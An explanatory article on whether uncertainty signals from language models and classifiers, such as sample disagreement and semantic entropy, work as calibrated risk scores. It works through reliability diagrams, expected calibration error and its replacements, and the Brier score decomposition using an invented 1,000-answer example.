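# Calibration of Untrained Uncertainty Signals Used as Risk Scores

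## What an untrained uncertainty signal is and what calibration asks of it

In statistics and forecasting, calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, about 80 percent of the days with an 80 percent forecast, and so on. The same test works for a machine that answers questions or labels images, provided each answer or label comes with a number to test.

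Models often provide a number that can serve as a risk score, although nobody designed it as a probability. A language model asked the same question ten times may give answers that disagree, and five image classifiers trained for the same task will disagree on some of the pictures. More disagreement tends to go with more mistakes, so it is a useful warning, and computing it takes no labelled data. But 40 percent disagreement does not necessarily mean a 40 percent chance of error.

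To test that reading, take one answer from the system. Let E = 1 if the answer is wrong and E = 0 if it is right. Let U be the signal, a number computed for that answer, with higher values meant to indicate more uncertainty. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, define an uncertainty measure in this loose way, as a function from a question and an answer to a real number. A risk score R has to meet a stiffer demand: it is a number from 0 to 1 that somebody offers as the probability that E = 1. Confidence is 1 − R. The risk score ought to match the actual error rate,

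P(E = 1 | U = u),

which is the share of wrong answers among all the cases where the signal has the value u. Nobody can compute that from the signal alone. It takes a set of cases in which somebody has checked the answers.

### What "untrained" and "passive" rule out

An untrained passive signal is a quantity that is read from a system's ordinary operation and has not been fitted to records of right and wrong answers. The system itself may be trained, as language models are. Some signals also need a second trained model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, but that model was not trained on the first model's mistakes. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of false model output, the "fit" stage for one such signal only loads the pretrained second model.

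A classifier trained on right and wrong answers falls outside the definition. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built one for comparison: a logistic regression that takes the language model's final internal state and predicts whether the model answered correctly. So does any map fitted afterwards. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, sorted the values of each signal into eight bins and gave each bin the error rate they found there in labelled cases, adjusted so that it never falls as the signal rises. What goes into that map is untrained. What comes out is not. (This is recalibration, and it needs labels.)

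A confidence percentage requested in the prompt is not a passive signal, because it is a self-report that the system would not have produced in its ordinary work. Repeated sampling takes extra runs but still counts as passive, because each run produces another ordinary answer.

Some cases are borderline. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained small predictors to estimate how much a model's repeated answers would vary, using its internal state during a single answer. The probes were trained on that variation and not on any record of errors, so their output still counts as unfitted to error. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) is harder to classify. The researchers first calibrated each network's probability of malignancy, then computed how far the networks disagreed. They didn't fit the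 disagreement itself to errors, but they computed it from calibrated probabilities.

An untrained signal can still be tested thoroughly against labels. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compute their agreement scores from the samples alone and use the correct answers only afterwards, to evaluate the scores.

### Four signals and their scales

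The cheapest signal is token entropy. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability p(v) to every token v in its vocabulary. The entropy at that position is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

with the sum running over the vocabulary. It is 0 when a single token has all the probability, and it reaches its ceiling, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. For 100,000 tokens and natural logarithms the ceiling is about 11.5. An answer has many positions, so Seifi and colleagues take either the mean or the maximum over them.

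The share of repeated samples that differ from the answer given needs no access to probabilities. Draw k further answers to the same question and count those that differ in substance from the first:

d = (number of samples that differ) / k.

The share of samples that disagree with the answer given, d, runs from 0 to 1. Papers often report its complement, the share that agrees. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the most frequent answer appears in 6 of 10 samples and scores 0.6. If that is also the answer given, d = 0.4.

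Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses the whole pattern of the samples. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers, put two answers in the same group if each logically implies the other, and compute the entropy over the groups. "Paris" and "It's Paris" then count as agreement. In the simpler, "discrete" version, with n_c of the N samples in group c,

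SE = −Σ (n_c / N) log(n_c / N).

Semantic entropy computed from counts has a maximum of log N, or 2.30 for ten samples. Huang and colleagues define it through the model's own probabilities instead, and report that values can exceed 100. Grouping is trivial when the answers are numbers or option letters, and *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) takes the entropy of the extracted answers directly.

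An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task, and its disagreement is the last of the four signals. The plainest measure is the variation ratio, which *Training Data Subset Search with Ensemble Active Learning* (2019) defines as the fraction of the M members that do not agree with the majority vote:

V = 1 − (votes for the most common label) / M.

It lies between 0 and 1 but never reaches 1, since the winning label has at least one vote. A finer measure, mutual information, works on the members' probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, let p_m be the probability from member m and p̄ the average over members. Then

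MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m), where H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

The thyroid study uses this measure with five networks. If all five give 0.5, both terms equal log 2 and MI is 0, because the networks agree even though each is as uncertain as it can be. The maximum MI for a yes-or-no question is log 2, about 0.69, which requires half the members to give 0 and half to give 1.

d and V are on a 0 to 1 scale, but the entropies and MI are not. A common remedy is to divide them by their largest possible value. *HalluScan* (2026) does this with semantic entropy, and *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) uses a normalised entropy for the votes of several image classifiers. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) also subtracts the normalised signal from 1 and treats the result as confidence.

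Dividing semantic entropy by log 10 puts it in the 0 to 1 range but does not calibrate it. Suppose that six of ten samples match the answer given, so d = 0.4. If the other four all give one rival answer, semantic entropy is 0.67, or 0.29 after division. If they give four different answers, it is 1.23, or 0.53 after division. The actual error rate could be 0.29 in the first case and 0.53 in the second, or 0.4 in both, but the calculation uses no information about errors. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of most such measures, which are based on the model's behaviour rather than the correctness of what it writes. Müller and colleagues exclude signals without a normalised 0 to 1 score from their calibration tests.

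### Calibration, base rate and discrimination

A risk score is calibrated if, for every value r that occurs,

P(E = 1 | R = r) = r.

If a risk score is calibrated, 30 percent of the answers with a score of 0.3 are wrong. The base rate, P(E = 1), is the share of all answers that are wrong.

Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well the signal ranks wrong answers above right ones, regardless of its scale. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher signal than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

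An uncertainty signal can be higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones without being calibrated. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011, first published in a journal in 1999) used a committee of models to label words with their parts of speech. The normalised entropy of the votes averaged 0.25 on words that the tagger got right and 0.66 on words it got wrong. This is good evidence that disagreement is associated with error, but calibration concerns the share of answers that are wrong at a given signal value, which these averages don't provide. If errors are rare, most words with an entropy of 0.66 could still have the right label.

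An invented data set makes the difference easy to compute. A system gives 1,000 answers, and someone checks them all. For each answer, the system also produces ten more samples, and d is the share of them that differ from the original answer. To keep the arithmetic short, d takes only four values here, although real samples would produce values at every tenth.

| d | Answers | Wrong | Right | Actual error rate |
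| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500 | 50 | 450 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 60 | 140 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 90 | 110 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 740 | 0.26 |

The base rate is 0.26. For the AUROC, pair every wrong answer with every right one, which makes 260 × 740 = 192,400 pairs. Each of the 60 wrong answers at d = 0.8 has a higher signal than the 700 right answers in the rows above it, for 42,000 pairs. The 90 wrong answers at d = 0.4 outrank 590 right ones each (53,100 pairs), and the 60 at d = 0.2 outrank 450 each (27,000). That makes 122,100 pairs in the correct order. Another 43,200 pairs are ties within a row and count half, so

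AUROC = (122,100 + 21,600) / 192,400 = 0.747.

The figure is in a realistic range, since Arana and colleagues found values from 0.64 to 0.80 for four commercial language models with five samples per question. It is also realistic that all ten samples repeat the same mistake for the 50 wrong answers at d = 0. In the small audit in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), three further samples all supported four of the nine errors from a DeepSeek model and two of the eight from Anthropic's Sonnet. Semantic entropy cannot detect such cases either, and Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. A second model may help. According to *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), when one model's samples agree, different models disagree more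 on wrong answers than on right ones.

### Why neither property implies the other

Exactly 26 percent of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so a risk score of 0.26 for every answer is perfectly calibrated. But this score cannot separate wrong answers from right ones, because every pair is tied, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses this constant predictor to argue that calibration cannot be the sole test of a confidence measure.

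Replacing each value of d with the error rate in its row gives a calibrated score with the values 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. Cubing that score changes the values to 0.001, 0.027, 0.091 and 0.216. The order is the same, so the AUROC is still exactly 0.747, but the new values are far too low as probabilities. At a risk of 0.001, the 500 answers in the first row should contain about half an error, but they contain 50. Across all 1,000 answers, the cubed scores predict about 46 errors, while the actual number is 260.

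The AUROC depends only on order, so squaring the scores, taking their logarithms or applying any other strictly increasing transformation leaves it unchanged. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that the scale is right. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, illustrate this with two answers, a wrong one with confidence 0.9 and a right one with confidence 0.99. The ranking is perfect, but the average confidence is about 0.95 when only half the answers are right. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026), which judges its signals by ranking, reports calibration error for completeness and states that there was no reason to expect calibration.

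Other calibrated scores lie between the constant and the full table. Merging the rows for d = 0.2 and d = 0.4 gives a group in which 150 of 400 answers are wrong, a rate of 0.375. A score with the values 0.10, 0.375 and 0.60 is also perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.731. Calibration does not determine how finely a score should sort the cases. Proper scoring rules, which are penalties whose expected value is lowest when the score equals the true probability, reflect both calibration and how finely the score sorts the cases.

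Whether a score is calibrated also depends on the set of cases. The constant score 0.26 matches the error rate on the full 1,000 answers but is far too low for the 100 with d = 0.8, of which 60 are wrong. Matta and colleagues warn that a score calibrated on a benchmark can be miscalibrated by any amount on a subset of it, and that subset may be what a user encounters.

Reading d itself as a risk score requires two assumptions. The first, which Matta and colleagues call sampling faithfulness, is that an answer's frequency among the samples equals the model's degree of belief in it. The second is that this degree of belief matches how often such answers are right. In the invented data, d doesn't match the error rate at any of its four values. At 0, it assigns no risk to 500 answers, 50 of which are wrong. It is also too low at 0.2 and 0.4, and too high at 0.8, where only 60 percent of the answers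 are wrong.

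## How to build and read a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows the stated risk on the horizontal axis and the actual error rate on the vertical axis. If a score is calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Mismatches like those of d in the invented data appear as points off the diagonal, so a reader can see the location, size and direction of each one.

The reliability diagram began as a table in meteorology. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the table to a 1920 work by Hallenbeck, who sorted six months of rain forecasts into ranges such as 10 to 20 percent and recorded how often it rained in each. The plot goes back to the weather researchers Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler in 1977 and the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg in 1983. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation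 and Temperature*, reported that American forecasters could state reliable probabilities from their own judgement. Machine learning researchers adopted the diagram in the 2000s.

### Drawing it from labelled cases

1. Group the answers by stated risk. Here d has only four values, so each value is a group. A score that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 needs ranges instead, which the literature calls bins.
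2. Average the stated risk within each group.
3. Count the wrong answers in each group and divide by the size of the group.
4. Plot one point per group, with the average stated risk across and the error rate up.
5. Underneath, add a bar chart of the number of answers in each group.

For the invented data, the points are (0, 0.10), (0.2, 0.30), (0.4, 0.45) and (0.8, 0.60), and the bars have heights 500, 200, 200 and 100.

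A common shortcut in step 2 is to plot a bin's midpoint instead of its average forecast. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) note both practices in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*. With ten equal bins, using midpoints would move the 500 answers at d = 0 to 0.05 and halve their apparent gap. The point at 0.4 would move to 0.45 and land exactly on the diagonal. Neither improvement is real, so the average is the better choice.

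The diagram is hard to interpret without the bar chart. Half of the answers sit at the left-hand point, so a gap there affects five times as many answers as a gap at the right-hand end. The bars also show how often the score departs from the base rate, which the Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide for users of its seasonal forecasts, calls sharpness. The constant score of 0.26 gives one point, exactly on the diagonal, and only the single bar shows that the score never distinguishes one answer from another. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) also argues for showing sharpness in the plot itself, because calibration curves alone made it hard to compare two methods of recalibration.

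### Reading the shape

Where the curve is above the diagonal, the fraction of wrong answers is higher than the score, so the score understates the risk; below the diagonal, it overstates the risk. The curve for d starts above the diagonal and ends below it. If straight lines join the points, the curve crosses the diagonal at a score of about 0.48.

The curve is flatter than the diagonal. From d = 0 to d = 0.8, the stated risk rises by 80 percentage points, but the actual error rate rises by only 50. A straight line fitted to the points, weighted by the number of answers, has a slope of 0.69. The stated risk is therefore too low when the samples are unanimous and too high when they disagree heavily. The Met Office's guide has a milder example of the same shape, in which events forecast with a probability of 65 percent happen about 55 percent of the time.

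*Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) uses fitted lines like this one to sort the shapes, and the American seasonal forecasts it examines include most of them. A slope well below 1 means that the stated probabilities are too extreme, as with the one-month forecasts of dry conditions (0.62). A slope well above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. Forecasts of warm seasons had slopes of about 2, so the forecasters could have used more extreme probabilities. When the line is nearly flat, the event is about equally common whatever the forecast, so the forecast is no help. Some of the long-range forecasts of dry seasons had negative slopes, around −0.5, which would mean that higher probabilities went with fewer dry seasons.

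The whole curve can also sit too high or too low. Wilks found that the shortest-range forecasts gave warm seasons an average probability of about 35 percent, but warm seasons occurred about 49 percent of the time because the late 1990s were warmer than the reference period. Those forecasts still separated warmer seasons from cooler ones. The invented data have a smaller shift of this kind, with an average d of 0.20 over all 1,000 answers and a base rate of 0.26. Their curve also has the wrong slope.

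Most machine-learning papers instead plot accuracy against confidence. Subtracting both coordinates from 1 converts between that plot and the risk plot used here, so the invented points become (1, 0.90), (0.8, 0.70), (0.6, 0.55) and (0.2, 0.40). This rotates the picture by 180 degrees, which keeps the slope and the size of every gap but swaps above and below the line. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, describe points above the line as underconfident and points below it as overconfident. A point below the line in such a paper is above the line here, and means that the risk is understated.

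The meaning of "overconfident" also differs. Wilks applies it to probabilities that are too extreme in either direction, which makes the whole curve for d overconfident. In machine learning, it usually means that confidence is higher than accuracy. That is true of the three left-hand points but not of the one at 0.8, where the system's answers are right more often than their confidence of 0.2 implies.

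### Signals without a probability scale

Entropy isn't on a 0 to 1 scale, so a plot of error rate against raw entropy has no diagonal to compare with and can't show miscalibration. The plot is still useful because it shows whether errors become more common as entropy rises, and where the curve flattens out.

To get a diagonal, somebody has to convert the signal to the 0 to 1 range, and the choice of conversion affects the result. Suppose that in the invented data every sample that differs from the given answer also differs from all the others. The semantic entropies for the four rows are then 0, 0.64, 1.23 and 2.16. Here are two ways to turn them into stated risks, with the error rates unchanged:

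| Semantic entropy | Divided by log 10 | 1 − e^(−entropy) | Actual error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 1.23 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2.16 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Both conversions keep the answers in the same order, so the AUROC is the same. But the average gap from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.105 for the first conversion and 0.164 for the second. The model and its answers are identical, so the extra 0.06 comes entirely from the conversion formula. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes the usual practice as taking confidence to be the additive inverse of uncertainty, but anyone converting an entropy this way must still choose a scale. The measured calibration of an entropy depends on both the entropy and the conversion, so a paper that reports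 it should state the conversion.

### Sampling noise

Even a perfectly calibrated score gives points off the diagonal, because the number of errors in a finite set of answers varies by chance. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2007) proposed consistency bars to show how far chance alone could move the points. The method assumes that the stated risks are true, repeatedly simulates outcomes from them, and marks the range in which the simulated error rates usually fall. An observed error rate outside its bar is hard to explain by chance.

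Because d takes only four values, the binomial distribution gives the ranges directly. The table shows the central 95 percent range for the number of wrong answers if d were the true risk.

| d | Answers | Expected wrong | Range by chance | Actually wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 29 to 51 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 66 to 94 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 72 to 88 | 60 |

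Of the four gaps, only the one at 0.4 could be noise. The row at d = 0 is a special case because a single error refutes a risk of exactly 0.

If the data set had 100 answers in the same proportions, the right-hand point would represent 6 errors in 10 answers, which is within the range of 5 to 10 expected by chance. The point at 0.2 would also be within its range. Only the 5 errors among 50 unanimous answers would still be clear evidence of miscalibration, and it would be unclear whether the top of the curve was too high. Wilks left out points with fewer than ten cases, which is sensible, though ten cases are still very few.

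Consistency bars are drawn around the diagonal, while confidence bands, which Dimitriadis and colleagues also provide, are drawn around the estimated curve and show where the true curve may plausibly lie. A diagram should be labeled with the kind it uses. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that both assume independent, or at least exchangeable, cases. A test set with twenty rewordings of each question would break that assumption, and the bands would be too narrow.

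### Choosing the bins, or doing without them

Scores with many distinct values need to be grouped into bins, and the two standard choices are equal-width and equal-count bins. Equal-width bins each cover the same range of scores, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, so they can be nearly empty where few scores fall. Equal-count bins avoid this by each holding the same number of answers, but they group very different stated risks together where answers are sparse.

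Wide bins hide gaps, while narrow bins have too few answers to estimate an error rate. The choice of bins can also change the diagram a great deal. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and got three drastically different diagrams. Equal-count bins were also unstable, usually because several identical forecasts fell on the boundary between two bins. Sampling-based signals are especially prone to such ties. In the invented data, half the answers have d = 0, so four equal-count bins of 250 would have to divide 500 identical values arbitrarily.

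Their alternative, CORP, uses the data to set the bins, assuming that the true error rate never falls as the stated risk rises. It starts with each distinct value of the score as its own group. Wherever a group has a lower error rate than the group before it, the algorithm merges the two and recomputes the rate, repeating until the rates no longer fall. This is a form of isotonic regression, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that researchers had long used it to recalibrate scores before anyone used it to draw the diagram.

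CORP leaves the four error rates in the invented data unchanged because they already rise with d. If only 50 of the 200 answers at d = 0.4 had been wrong, the error rate there would have been 0.25, below the 0.30 at d = 0.2. CORP would then have merged the two groups into one with 110 errors in 400 answers and drawn a flat segment at 0.275. In the Niamey data, CORP drew a long flat segment for a 52-member weather ensemble, giving all forecasts from 21/52 to 42/52 an estimated rain probability of 0.481.

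In simulations, Dimitriadis and colleagues compared CORP with 5, 10 and 50 fixed bins and with several equal-count schemes. CORP had the smallest error in nearly every setting. The exception was a nearly horizontal true curve, for which a very small number of bins did slightly better. This exception matters for untrained signals because a useless signal produces a horizontal curve. CORP also assumes that the curve rises. That assumption is less safe for untrained signals than for weather forecasts. If errors became rarer at the highest values of a signal, CORP would show a plateau there instead of a fall, so the raw error rates are worth checking too.

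Błasiok and Nakkiran smooth the curve instead. At each point on the axis, they average the outcomes, weighted by a bell curve so that answers with a nearby stated risk count most. They reflect the bell curve at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside that range. This matters for d, which is exactly 0 for half the answers. They still have to choose the width of the bell curve, which *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (2022) treats as the same problem as choosing the width of a bin. As an alternative, that paper proposes plotting cumulative differences between predictions and outcomes. Błasiok and Nakkiran base the width on the calibration error itself.

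### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For each group b, let n_b be the number of answers, r_b the average stated risk and e_b the error rate. With N answers in all,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |e_b − r_b|.

This is the average vertical gap between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers. For d it is

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.10.

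An ECE of 0.10 means that the stated risk is off by ten percentage points on average. Half of that error comes from the unanimous answers. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so it doesn't show that the risk is too low in three groups and too high in the fourth. A related measure, the maximum calibration error, is the largest gap, here 0.20.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For the invented data, two equal-width bins, split at 0.5, still give an ECE of 0.10, but two equal-count bins give 0.06. The first equal-count bin holds the 500 answers at d = 0, and the second holds the rest. In the second bin, the understated risks at 0.2 and 0.4 nearly cancel the overstated risk at 0.8, so the average stated risk is 0.40 and the error rate is 0.42. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) found cases where changing the number of bins reversed which of two predictions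 looked better calibrated. ECE-sweep, which *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* uses for all its measurements, is a partial remedy. It uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

Small samples inflate ECE. If a score exactly equals the true risks in the four groups (0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60), its true ECE is 0. Chance gaps would still produce an average ECE of about 0.02 on a fresh set of 1,000 answers and about 0.06 on 100 answers, and the latter is more than half the ECE of the clearly miscalibrated d. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) showed that this bias shrinks with more data and depends on sample size most strongly for well-calibrated models. Comparing ECE before and after recalibration is therefore unreliable on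 a small test set, because the bias differs between the two measurements. Coarse bins lower ECE, because gaps in opposite directions cancel within a bin. This can offset the small-sample bias, but not reliably.

The constant score of 0.26 has an ECE of 0 on the invented data, although it is useless for choosing which answers to check. On 1,000 new answers from the same four groups, it would average an ECE of about 0.01, compared with 0.02 for the score that states each group's true risk, because there is less sampling noise in one large group than in four small ones. Aiming for a low ECE can therefore favor a score that discards information about risk.

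### Replacements for ECE

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) addresses that incentive. It calls a measure truthful if stating the true probabilities gives the lowest expected value, and argues that all earlier calibration measures fail this test on finite samples. Its remedy squares the difference between expected and actual errors in each group and sums the squares over the groups. Because the variances of independent outcomes add up, the expected total for the true risks in the four groups is 45 + 42 + 49.5 + 24 = 160.5. The constant score, which puts all 1,000 answers in one group, has the same expected total, so merging the groups no longer brings an advantage. The paper builds on this idea to define the averaged two-bin calibration error, whose expected value is lowest only when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

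ECE can also jump when the scores barely change. If the constant score of 0.26 is lowered by 0.001 for every right answer and raised by 0.001 for every wrong one, the ECE without bins rises from 0 to 0.38, because every answer at 0.259 is now right and every answer at 0.261 is wrong. SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran derive from their smoothed diagram, avoids this jump. It averages the smoothed gaps between outcome and stated risk, using the one smoothing width that equals the resulting error. They prove that SmoothECE is at most twice the square root of the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictions. That distance is no more than 0.001 in this example, so SmoothECE stays below about 0.064. For d, SmoothECE is about 0.099, almost the same as ECE, because the points on opposite sides of the diagonal are too far apart for the smoothing to blend them.

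*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with any fitted curve and shows that even a rough curve gives a correct estimate of the average absolute gap if it lies on the correct side of the diagonal at each stated risk. For d, the curve only has to lie above the diagonal at the first three values and below it at 0.8. Adding the surplus errors in the first three groups (50, 20 and 10) to the shortfall of 20 in the fourth and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.10 again. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), which proposes a measure called rankECE, finds that the bias in a squared version of binned ECE becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the Estimated Calibration Index, which is based on each point's distance from the diagonal, as less biased than ECE on average but still prone to overestimate.

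Some of the new measures ask a different question, namely how dangerous the gaps are. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that ECE treats a gap of 0.05 the same at a confidence of 0.55 and at 0.95, though the second is a much larger share of the stated risk. Their Calibrated Size Ratio divides each error by the risk stated for it:

CSR = (1/N) Σ 1/r, summed over the wrong answers.

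A calibrated score gives a CSR of about 1, and higher values indicate overconfidence. For d the ratio is undefined, because 50 wrong answers have a stated risk of 0. If those zeros are replaced with 0.01, CSR is 5.6, and if they are replaced with 0.001, it is 50.6, while ECE stays near 0.10 in both cases. CSR therefore detects the worst feature of d, but its value depends almost entirely on the number chosen to replace the zeros. Sumler and colleagues use a signed measure, the Entropic Calibration Difference, which also penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Its weakness for risk scores is that stating 0.5 for every answer gives a perfect 0, whatever the base rate.

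A constant risk of 0.26 also has a CSR of 1, so Martin-Maroto and colleagues pair CSR with confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of all stated confidence placed on correct answers. The constant scores 0.74, which is the plain accuracy, and d scores 0.795. But the calibrated version of d, with risks of 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, scores only 0.783, because more extreme confidence can raise this measure even when the extra confidence is unjustified.

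## What the Brier score and log-loss measure

ECE can favor a useless constant score, and confidence-weighted accuracy can favor an exaggerated one. Strictly proper scoring rules avoid both problems because their expected penalty is lowest only when the score equals the true risk. The Brier score and log-loss are the two commonly used rules of this kind.

### The penalty for a single answer

Let r be the stated risk, with E = 1 for a wrong answer and E = 0 for a right one, as before. The penalties are

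Brier = (r − E)²

log-loss = −log r if the answer is wrong, −log(1 − r) if it is right.

Log-loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. For a stated risk of 0.2, the Brier penalty is 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, and the log-loss is 0.22 and 1.61 nats, respectively. Each score for a data set is the average over its answers, and lower is better.

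Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave weather forecasters no reason to forecast anything other than what they expected. His original score adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern version. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952.

To see that both are strictly proper, suppose that an answer is wrong with true probability q. The expected Brier penalty is

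q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only (r − q)² depends on r. It is 0 at r = q and positive everywhere else, so the true probability is the only minimum. The expected log-loss is

−q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r),

and its slope in r is (r − q) / (r(1 − r)). The slope is negative below q and positive above it, so the expected penalty falls until r reaches q and then rises. (If q is exactly 0 or 1, the minimum is at that end of the scale.)

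Even a risk score equal to the true probability q has an expected penalty, which is q(1 − q) for the Brier score and the entropy H(q) for log-loss. An answer with a true risk of 0.1 therefore has an expected Brier penalty of at least 0.09. For this reason, Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, treats a Brier score of 0 as a likely sign of a mistake in the analysis rather than a perfect model.

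The plain distance |r − E| is a similar-looking penalty, but it is not proper. Its expected value is q + r(1 − 2q), which is lowest at r = 0 whenever q is below one half. On the invented data, stating a risk of 0 for every answer gives the best average distance of the three options compared, 0.26. Raw d gives 0.268, and the correct risks, which are the actual error rates of each row, give the worst, 0.321.

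The zero–one loss depends only on whether the stated risk is on the right side of 0.5. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* uses it as the standard example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, since two scores that always fall on the same side of 0.5 as each other get the same loss. Here, d and the row error rates both exceed 0.5 only for the 100 answers at d = 0.8, so both misclassify 240 of the 1,000 answers.

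Researchers have also used improper scores without noticing. An international project for testing earthquake forecasts ranked models by a "parimutuel gambling score", which treats forecasts as bets against one another. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) proved in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that this score is improper whenever three or more forecasts compete. It is proper for two, but still misleads if each model is scored separately against a common reference. In one of their examples, the true chance of an earthquake is 0.001 and the reference forecast is 0.004, but a forecast of 0 gets the best expected score.

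### Murphy's decomposition

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score of a data set has three parts. The algebra is the same as in the proof above. Take all the answers with stated risk r_k, and let e_k be their actual error rate and w_k their share of the data set. Their average penalty is

(r_k − e_k)² + e_k(1 − e_k).

Now average over the groups, and write ē for the base rate. The average of e_k² is ē² plus the variance of the e_k, so the average of e_k(1 − e_k) is ē(1 − ē) minus that variance. This gives

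Brier = Σ w_k (r_k − e_k)² − Σ w_k (e_k − ē)² + ē(1 − ē),

or miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

The miscalibration term is the average squared gap between the points of the reliability diagram and the diagonal. Most of the literature calls it "reliability", which is confusing because a higher value is worse. Resolution is the average squared distance between the points and a horizontal line at the base rate. It grows as the signal better separates safe answers from risky ones, regardless of the signal's numerical values. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the fraction of answers that are wrong.

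For raw d, the groups contribute as follows.

| d | Share of answers | Error rate | Miscalibration | Resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0050 | 0.0128 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.0020 | 0.0003 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.0005 | 0.0072 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.0040 | 0.0116 |
| All | 1 | 0.26 | 0.0115 | 0.0319 |

The base-rate uncertainty is 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924, so

Brier = 0.0115 − 0.0319 + 0.1924 = 0.1720.

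Squaring gives wider gaps more weight. The 100 answers at d = 0.8 contributed much less to the ECE than the 500 unanimous ones, but here they contribute nearly as much because their gap is twice as wide. The answers at d = 0.2 add almost nothing to resolution because their error rate of 0.30 is very close to the base rate, so a user learns very little from seeing d = 0.2.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* also interprets the terms as differences between Brier scores. Replacing each value of d with the error rate of its row lowers the Brier score from 0.1720 to 0.1605, and this decrease is the miscalibration term. Stating 0.26 for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.1924, and the resolution is the difference between that score and 0.1605.

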